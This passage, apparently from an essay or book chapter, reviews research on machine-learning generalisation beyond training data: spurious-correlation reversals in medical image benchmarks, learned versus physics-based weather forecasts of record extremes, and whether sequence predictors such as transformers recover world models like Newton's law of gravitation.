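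On the tissue slides, models with higher held-out accuracy can even be less accurate at a new hospital. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks many times. For most of the networks, longer retraining slightly raised held-out accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models retrained longest, as earlier studies had in effect done. They found inverse relations to some degree on four of five other datasets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, proved that wrong training labels, combined with many irrelevant features, can cause large errors in a new setting for linear classifiers. They also found that this combination can make the relation between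 held-out accuracy and accuracy in the new setting negative.

Accuracy on the line is still the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the third premise. It suggests that the inductive biases of ordinary learners often favour rules that hold beyond the recorded data. The strength of this evidence depends on which changes of setting the test sets include. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular test sets leave out the changes that would make a shortcut fail. That may be right, but if researchers kept only the test sets on which shortcuts fail, they could learn how bad the failures can be but not how common they are.

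### Subsets where the relation reverses

An average over a whole test set could hide many cases on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such cases in existing popular test sets, using a method they call OODSelect.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the original data. For each one, record its held-out accuracy and which of the new cases it gets right.
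2. Give each new case a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the weighted new cases as low as possible.
3. Penalise any departure from a chosen subset size. The weights end up close to 0 or 1, and the cases near 1 form the subset.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

If $a_{\text{ID}}$ lists the models' held-out accuracies, $a^{s}_{\text{OOD}}$ their accuracies on new cases with weights $s$, and $S$ is the chosen size, the second and third steps amount to

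$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^d}\ \operatorname{corr}\big(a_{\text{ID}},a^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j\Big)^2$$

where $d$ is the number of new cases and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The X-ray models classified films as normal or abnormal. They were trained on four collections and tested on 71,433 new films from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between the models' held-out accuracy and their accuracy on all the new films was 0.85, but on a subset of 50,000 of those films (70 per cent) it was −0.83.

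The next table gives the largest subset of each dataset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as reversed, meaning the correlation is −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

| New cases | Number | Correlation, all cases | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
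|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
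| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but for the sketches and hospital 5, the rank correlation in these subsets is positive, so a few unusual models probably account for the reversal. The X-ray figure at 55,000 films is also uncertain, since it appears as −0.60 elsewhere in the paper.

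### Does choosing the subsets afterwards inflate the effect?

OODSelect picks cases by their effect on the number it then reports, so that number is probably somewhat inflated. Leaving out cases can easily reverse which of two models scores higher, even when neither uses a shortcut. Suppose two such models both classify 65 of 100 films correctly, model A alone gets another 15 right, model B alone gets another 8 right, and both miss the remaining 12. Model A is better, by 80 to 73. If 10 of the films that only A got right are left out, B wins by 73 to 70 on the other 90.

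It is harder to create a reversal just by picking films when there are hundreds of models. Salaudeen and colleagues also measured the final correlations on models they had not used in the selection, so accidents that affected only the first group of models would not carry over to the second. In a stricter check, they chose the subset with some families of network and tested it on others. The correlation changed in strength, but the X-ray reversal remained. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation. There are therefore many films on which better models tend to do worse.

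The researchers held out models but not films. They chose the subsets and measured the correlations on the same films, so the results do not show that a similar share of next year's patients would be affected. Testing that would require describing the subset using half the films, then looking for the same reversal among the films in the other half that fit the description.

It is mostly unclear what sets the selected images apart. The selected X-rays differed slightly from the full set in patients' sex and race and in some diagnoses. One label, for disease of the lining of the lungs, applied to 68 per cent of the selected X-rays and 61 per cent of all X-rays. The researchers also asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but they acknowledge that the method was unreliable. For the everyday photographs, one answer was "x-ray or radiographic".

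A reversal can also have causes other than shortcuts. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, had already built a set of 1,000 small photographs on which accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points as ordinary accuracy rose by 20. They found similar images in ordinary held-out data, where there is no shift. One, labelled "Dalmatian", shows a Dalmatian with a football. Weak models get it right, while stronger ones also recognise the ball and sometimes name that instead. Ambiguous or wrong labels explain the reversal on some of these images but not all.

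Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out bad labels by checking the images that models most often got wrong, where the correlation was usually near zero. This check does not rule out images like the Dalmatian, which weak models get right. Stronger evidence comes from their tests of general models that connect images with text and had no special training on these tasks. On the selected X-rays, the general models that were more accurate on the original data were also more accurate on the subset, with a correlation of 0.94. If the labels were the problem, the better general models should have been affected too. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what the specialised models learned from the original data, as one would expect of a shortcut, although the general models may have seen some of these public images before.

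MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that, in the X-ray study, some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at the second. The researchers identified these patients only after learning which X-rays each model had got right. The better models still did better across all the patients combined, so they must have gained more on the remaining quarter than they lost on the rest. A correlation also does not show the size of the loss, which could be one percentage point or twenty.

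A hospital choosing one model for everyone would therefore still do well to prefer the more accurate one. It could then check the model's accuracy on groups that its doctors can name before seeing any results, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain.

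## Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Failures beyond the training data are easier to study in weather forecasting than in hospitals, where many things change at once. Most learned forecasting models are trained on the same well-documented data, physicists know the main laws that govern the atmosphere, and anyone can check a forecast a few days later. New record highs and lows also occur every year, so there are always new cases beyond the range of past data.

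### Two kinds of forecast

A physics-based model uses the equations of motion to calculate future weather from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. It has to approximate anything smaller than its grid, such as individual storm clouds, but its equations work the same way when the weather breaks a historical record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind. It issues a single detailed forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different states to show a range of possible outcomes.

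A learned model uses a neural network instead of the equations. Its developers usually train it on ERA5, and most use the data from 1979 onwards. ERA5 is ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state six or twelve hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days.

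Learned models now do better than physics-based ones on most standard measures. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) review 73 published studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. They note that the learned model GraphCast beat the physics-based HRES on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and that GenCast, a learned ensemble model, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320. These measures average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so a model could do well on them and still forecast record-breaking weather poorly.

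### Training without strong cyclones

One way to find out whether a model can predict unprecedented events is to remove a type of event from its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an early learned model. They measured the strength of a tropical cyclone by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms, and prepared three versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

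- the full data;
- the data without any moment at which the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- the data without a random quarter, chosen so that all the strong cyclones remained.

The researchers trained FourCastNet five times on each version of the training data, starting from different random weights each time. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category, which they defined as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5.

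Hurricane Lee, which intensified very quickly in 2023, was one of the 20 storms. Almost all the forecasts from models trained with strong cyclones predicted pressures below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The forecasts from models trained without them stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, predicting a moderate storm instead of a devastating one. The other storms showed the same pattern. When a forecast started after a cyclone's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken, back towards pressures in their training data. Models trained without a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it, so the poor forecasts were not due to having less data.

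The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, so a forecaster would have had no warning from their average scores. Messori and colleagues describe a similar result from 2019 with a much simpler system, a chaotic set of three equations. A network reproduced the system almost perfectly when the training data covered all its states, but did very badly on any region the researchers had left out.

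Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic law of cyclones. A short way above the surface, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the outward effect of the storm's rotation and the Earth's. The forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, and training on the full data did not noticeably help. The models trained on the full data could therefore predict that a storm would become very strong and still get its physics wrong.

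This is strong evidence about FourCastNet, but the researchers chose that model partly because training it takes little compute. They expect newer models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but they call this speculation. They also think models might learn some other kinds of extreme weather from weaker examples.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, ran a much broader test on existing models. For each calendar month and land grid cell outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in the ERA5 data for 1979–2017. They looked for values beyond these limits in 2018 and 2020. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. One heatwave can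 break records in many neighbouring cells, so these cases are not independent.

The researchers compared HRES with three learned models that each produce a single forecast (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi). Over all days, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). The gap was widest at short lead times.

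The learned models also predicted too few records, and the further a new record went beyond the old one, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if their predictions had an "implicit (soft) cap" close to the most extreme value in the training data. They think ensembles of learned forecasts would probably have the same difficulty, because these models are trained on the same data.

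### Why a forecast of the average falls short on record days

Even the best possible forecast can fall short of records, and by more when the record is larger. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the forecast is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know two days ahead, the temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees. The best forecast is then 39, and its errors average out to zero over many such days.

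Now suppose the old record is 39.5 degrees. On the days that break it, the temperature is 40 or 42, averaging 41, so the forecast is 2 degrees too low on average. On the days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees, the temperature is 42 and the forecast is 3 degrees too low. The forecast has not changed, but selecting the hottest days has removed the cooler days on which it was too high.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove this in general. Write $Z$ for the temperature, $I$ for the information available to the forecaster and $\mu=\mathbb{E}[Z\mid I]$ for the ideal forecast of the average. If the temperature could end up on either side of a threshold $u$, then

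$$\mu-\mathbb{E}[Z\mid I,\ Z>u]<0$$

and raising $u$ makes the shortfall larger or leaves it the same. So the growing underestimates that Zhang and colleagues found do not by themselves show that the learned models have a cap. Statisticians call the wider problem the forecaster's dilemma: if people judge forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme, someone who always predicts extremes will look good.

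This doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES had picked one of the four temperatures at random, its forecasts on record days would still have averaged 39, which is 2 degrees too low. Its root-mean-square error would have been 3.2 degrees, compared with 2.2 for the constant forecast of 39. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that comparing HRES with the learned models is unfair, because HRES forecasts one possible course of the weather, including its extremes, while the learned models predict an average. But they also found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble for more than 80 per cent of the heat records in 2022. A random member of the ensemble would be above the average only about half the time, so forecasting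 a single outcome does not fully explain why HRES was above it so often.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that the learned models failed only because the records were new. They tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had adjusted to ECMWF's data for 2016–2021, a period that includes the records of 2020. HRES still predicted those records better than this version did.

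### Which reconstruction counts as the truth

Much of HRES's advantage on temperature depends on the data used to check the forecasts. No network of thermometers covers the whole planet, so researchers usually compare forecasts with a reconstruction. One is ERA5, which has a grid of about 31 km. Another is HRES-fc0, which consists of the starting states of the HRES forecasts. It comes from newer versions of ECMWF's model and has a grid of about 9 km. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of checking the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. They also checked HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES was again the most accurate.

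Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and checked every model against both reconstructions. The table shows typical errors in forecasts two days ahead, in degrees for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind. For each type of weather, both rows use the same forecasts and the same selected records.

| Records | Taken as the truth | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
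|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold | HRES-fc0 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

All three learned models forecast heat and cold better than HRES when scored against ERA5, but worse when scored against HRES-fc0. Each type of model does best on the data closest to its own. For wind, HRES is better on both datasets.

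To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues had also compared models on cases where both forecasts predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better, but they used HRES-fc0 as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases the same way for heat, the ranking again depended on which reconstruction was used as the truth. Against ERA5, GraphCast's typical error was 1.07 degrees and HRES's was 1.31. Against HRES-fc0, GraphCast's was 1.09 and HRES's was 0.90.

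The two reconstructions differ on which records were broken. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both. HRES-fc0 had many more in mountains and along coasts, where a coarse grid smooths out local differences. They consider HRES-fc0 more reliable because it has finer detail and includes more observations. That seems reasonable, but neither reconstruction is a direct measurement.

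### Ensembles on record heat

Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models are still better at predicting record-breaking weather. Nearly all their evidence on this came from learned models that produce a single forecast, and their review left out preprints. Two preprints from October 2026 tested learned ensembles, which do not have to reduce the possible outcomes to an average. In the example with four temperatures, an ensemble with one member at each temperature would give a 50 per cent chance that the record would be broken.

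Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's ensemble with two learned ones, Google's WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast for operational use, on land temperatures in 2022. With HRES-fc0 as the truth, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, depending on the lead time, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast. WeatherNext 2 has 64 members and ECMWF's ensemble has 50, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

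One such miss occurred during the heatwave of July 2022, when Britain first reached 40 degrees. The day before the peak in London, every member of ECMWF's ensemble predicted a temperature below the one HRES-fc0 later gave. Both learned ensembles assigned substantial probability to temperatures near it.

The researchers also applied a simple statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. This cut the share of missed records to between 9 and 16 per cent, about the same as WeatherNext 2. The physics-based forecasts therefore contained more information about record heat than their raw output suggested. However, the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and the learned models still did better on the Brier score, a fuller measure of accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted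 as 1 if a record was broken and 0 if not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for record heat was 24 per cent better than the uncorrected ensemble's. The correction improved the ensemble's score by 14 per cent.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations support the result but show a smaller advantage. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10 per cent better than the ECMWF ensemble's three days ahead, and 19 per cent better three and a half days ahead. The learned ensembles still missed about half of the station records, while ECMWF's missed 62 to 63 per cent. Results were mixed when the forecasts were scored against ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead.

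Van Velthoven and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and three smaller learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind. They used a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than $z$, $x$ the actual temperature and $u$ the old record. The penalty is

$$\int_u^\infty\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

where $\mathbf 1\{x\le z\}$ is 1 if $x$ is no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. In the four-temperature example, a forecast of exactly 39 has no penalty on days without a record, but a penalty of 0.5 if the temperature reaches 40 and 2.5 if it reaches 42. That averages 0.75. The ensemble with four members has a penalty of 0.25 on three of the four kinds of day and 1.25 on the hottest, which averages 0.5.

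Scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles had penalties for record heat that were 18 to 34 per cent lower than ECMWF's two days ahead and 2 to 10 per cent lower ten days ahead. For record cold, their penalties were 34 to 41 per cent lower two days ahead and 9 to 17 per cent lower ten days ahead. When the researchers raised the heat threshold above the old record by twice the usual year-to-year variation in the month's maximum, the learned ensembles' penalties were 55 to 62 per cent lower than ECMWF's two days ahead.

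Most of the learned models' advantage in forecasting the most extreme heat came from fewer false alarms. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, which may partly reflect a mismatch between ERA5, which was used to set the thresholds, and the climate of ECMWF's current model. In the 28 cases that passed the higher threshold, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18 per cent worse than ECMWF's. The results therefore don't show that learned models are especially good at predicting the most extreme heat, particularly as there were so few cases and some probably belonged to the same heatwaves.

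The results for extreme cold are more convincing. In the 203 cases beyond the equivalent threshold, WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half of ECMWF's, so the learned model was better at predicting extremes that actually happened.

### Weaker results for wind

The learned ensembles had a less consistent advantage on wind. Two days ahead, three of the four models that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested had penalties for record wind that were 16 to 19 per cent lower than ECMWF's, but the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, had a penalty 29 per cent higher. Ten days ahead, for winds well beyond the old record, only one of the four was still better than ECMWF's ensemble.

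Learned models predict the paths of tropical cyclones well but tend to underestimate their winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on cyclones from 2025. For about 90 per cent of 41 storms, FGN gave a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble to the places where the storm went. But FGN underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of HRES-fc0 on average. GenCast had a similar weakness.

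The training data probably explain part of this. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and its peak winds were even further below those in HRES-fc0 than FGN's were. FGN's developers had adjusted the model to HRES-fc0 after training it on ERA5, but the strength of its storms still resembled ERA5. The test also included every cyclone of at least hurricane strength with enough usable forecasts, so most of the storms were not unprecedented. Weak winds in these forecasts are therefore not good evidence that the model can't extrapolate.

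FGN reproduced the way winds strengthen as pressure falls, although its training had scored each variable separately. The rank correlation between wind speed and pressure was −0.83 in its forecasts and −0.88 in HRES-fc0. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model has learned the mechanism behind the relationship.

Learned models have also predicted the position of other extreme weather better than its intensity. Messori and colleagues describe a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 and lowered the temperature by more than 34 degrees in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and location better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. However, the learned models did not reproduce how abruptly the temperature fell.

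### Local records and unprecedented events

The success of learned ensembles on record heat is consistent with FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones, because a local record need not be unusual for a model trained on the whole globe. For example, 40 degrees was a record for London but is common in southern Spain. Conversely, Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

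Sun and colleagues trained ten more copies of FourCastNet to test whether the model could learn from strong cyclones in other regions. Five had no strong cyclones from the western Pacific in their training data, and the other five had none from the North Atlantic. On Category 5 storms in the region where they had seen no strong cyclones, these models did much better than models trained without strong cyclones anywhere. They predicted that all the tested storms would intensify, and for many of them the forecast pressure fell well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, the models trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full data.

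Training examples have to come from the right kind of storm. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help with forecasting strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy mainly from the heat released when water vapour condenses, whereas mid-latitude storms depend on temperature differences between air masses. Wind and pressure are therefore related differently in the two kinds of storm.

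When rain flooded Dubai in April 2024, one place in the United Arab Emirates received 259.5 mm in 24 hours, apparently a national record, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about as much as it normally gets in a year and a half. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast had predicted the event eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the maximum for the region in its training data. They attribute this to the model having learned from similar storms in other regions, an effect they call translocation, and found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms.

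A forecaster who wants to know whether a learned model can handle a possible event should therefore look for comparable events anywhere in its training data, not just check the local maximum. If there are none, weaker events may not determine what a stronger one would do, just as the values between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ did not determine how the curve continued. No one has yet established how far this applies to the newer ensembles. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining models without the extremes, as was done with FourCastNet, to see how much the models' forecasts depend on similar events in the data.

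## Whether accurate prediction recovers the world behind the data

FGN's forecasts did not show whether the model had learned why winds strengthen as pressure falls. The same doubt applies to any accurate predictor. It may contain a world model, meaning an internal account of the states and laws behind the data that it can use for tasks other than its training task, or it may rely on patterns that help only with that task. If accurate predictors usually contained world models, gaps in a record would matter much less, because a model that had learned the laws could apply them where nobody had taken readings.

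### Kepler and Newton

In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This gave very accurate predictions of where the planets would be, but it did not explain the ellipses and was little help with other problems. Isaac Newton later found a law for the force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

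$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, it yields Kepler's ellipses, and it also applies to tides and falling apples.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained only to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the position of every body at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. A network could have scored that well either by continuing ellipses or by calculating forces, so the researchers needed a different test to tell which the transformer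 was doing.

### The inductive bias probe

Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. The simplest world they studied is a line of five squares. A counter starts on square 1, and each move takes it one square right (R), takes it one square left (L) or leaves it where it is (S). The network learns to predict the next move from lists of moves that don't show the counter's position. The lists R, S, R and R, R, S both put the counter on square 3, so a network with a world model should treat them alike in any new task that depends only on the square.

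The probe has five steps.

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to each input. Here the state is the square.
2. Invent a task that depends only on the state. Toss a coin for each square to label it 0 or 1, and give 100 lists of moves the labels of their squares.
3. Train a copy of the network further on those 100 examples, then record its answers for other lists.
4. Repeat this with 100 invented tasks.
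5. Check how often the network gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state, and different answers to two inputs in different states.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the state of input $x$, and $m_D(x)$ for the network's answer after further training on task $D$. The two scores are based on

$$P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)\quad\text{and}\quad P\big(m_D(x)\neq m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

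Vafa and colleagues rescale the two scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary, because a network that gave the same answer for every input would score perfectly on same-state pairs.

They also applied the probe to Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on 64 squares. The networks had learned from the moves of 20 million games. They used 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders, so a network could not succeed just by recognising which moves had been played. The table compares untrained networks with networks that had first learned to predict moves. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step, and Mamba-2 is a newer one that also carries a running summary forward.

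| Network | Had learned to predict moves | Five squares, same state | Five squares, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | No | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | No | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2 | Yes | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | No | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
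| Transformer | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

After the networks were trained to predict moves, each one's top prediction was always legal on the five squares and legal about 90 per cent of the time in Othello. But the transformer trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

The networks seem to have learned which moves are legal instead of where the discs are. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, they often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. In the probe, they also gave more similar answers for two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. This makes sense, because they were trained only to predict the next move, much like the agents of Richens and colleagues that pursue only immediate results.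 Two boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so a perfect predictor of whole games would have to track the discs. These networks predicted well but not perfectly, so they could rely on a cruder representation of the game.

Networks with better probe scores also did better when the researchers trained them on new questions about the board, such as which player had more discs.

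### Five false laws of gravity

For orbits, the state is the planet's position and velocity relative to the star, and the masses. The researchers built each invented task from these quantities. The transformer often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

They then trained it to predict the force itself. When they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. A very simple method that received the true states did well with the same share of examples. The researchers also trained the transformer on forces from thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula, to summarise its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different laws. Two of them were

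$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\!\Big(r+8569.2+\frac{1}{m_1}\Big)$$

Three of the five laws did not include the distance. With the true states as input, the same procedure produced Newton's law every time.

Symbolic regression returns a formula whatever data it is given, so these formulas are not evidence that the network had learned those laws. $\cos(\cos(\cdot))$ always lies between 0.54 and 1, so there was probably not much of a pattern to find. The recorded orbits also may not have been enough to recover the force law, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a heavy star, although the force is proportional to that mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two correct forces from every test system, which is enough in principle to work out the effect of the masses. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar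 masses, and the formula was wrong there too, with a force proportional to $m_1/e^{r}$.

### A transformer that represents forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suspected the design of the network and changed three things about it.

Liu and colleagues began with how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers, as language models do with words. These lists start out random, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of the true coordinates from its lists accounted for 86 per cent of their variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that places points so inaccurately will have difficulty computing $1/r^2$.

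More data helps with this, but finer bins need more of it. In small experiments on waves, the unexplained share of the variation was roughly proportional to $V^{1.33}/D^{1.15}$ for $V$ bins and $D$ training examples. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the unexplained share the same.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that feed into later predictions and grow, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

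Finally, they shortened the network's memory. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\mathbf r_{i+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_{i-1}-\frac{GM}{|\mathbf r_i|^3}\,\mathbf r_i\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$ and $M$ is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. The two latest positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, but only for a network that calculates the pull or something equivalent. A network that sees 100 positions has another option, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue it.

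To find out which method a network used, Liu and colleagues looked for weighted sums of its internal values that matched the force or the shape of the ellipse, a technique called linear probing. In the network that saw two positions, the match was almost perfect for the force ($R^2\approx0.999$) and weaker for the ellipse (about 0.9). In the network that saw 100 positions, $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

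So a transformer can form an internal representation of Newton's force, and the failure that Vafa and colleagues found was not inevitable. But Liu and colleagues used linear probing, which shows that a quantity is present inside a network. They did not run the inductive bias probe that Vafa and colleagues used, which tests whether the network relies on the right states when it learns something new. Their problem was also easier, because every planet orbited a star of the same mass and the pull therefore depended only on the planet's position.

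The comparison between short and long memory is the most informative because it used the same kind of orbits for both. The data fitted Kepler's account and Newton's equally well, and the design of the network determined which it learned. The networks with longer memories predicted more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so choosing by held-out error would have favoured Kepler's account. The researchers obtained Newton's because they knew that his law needs only two positions, much as the people who encoded $x$ as a point on a circle knew that the wave repeats. Their assumption was less specific, though, and would be a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar system, because in much of physics what happens next depends only on the present state.

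If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, a network that uses the last two positions would soon be using only positions from the new path, while one that fits an ellipse to the last 100 would still be mixing positions from both paths. Liu and colleagues expect networks that represent forces to cope better with unfamiliar situations of this general kind, but they did not test this.

### The octopus and the bear

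Language models are also sequence predictors, trained on recorded text. The idea that a machine could learn what words mean from text alone goes back to the 1950s. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, trace it to the linguist Zellig Harris, who proposed that the contexts in which a word occurs reveal its meaning.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to ...". They define form as the words themselves, and meaning as the link between the words and what a speaker intends to convey. In their best-known illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can pass itself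 off as one of the speakers. Then the other speaker asks how to use sticks to fend off a bear. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

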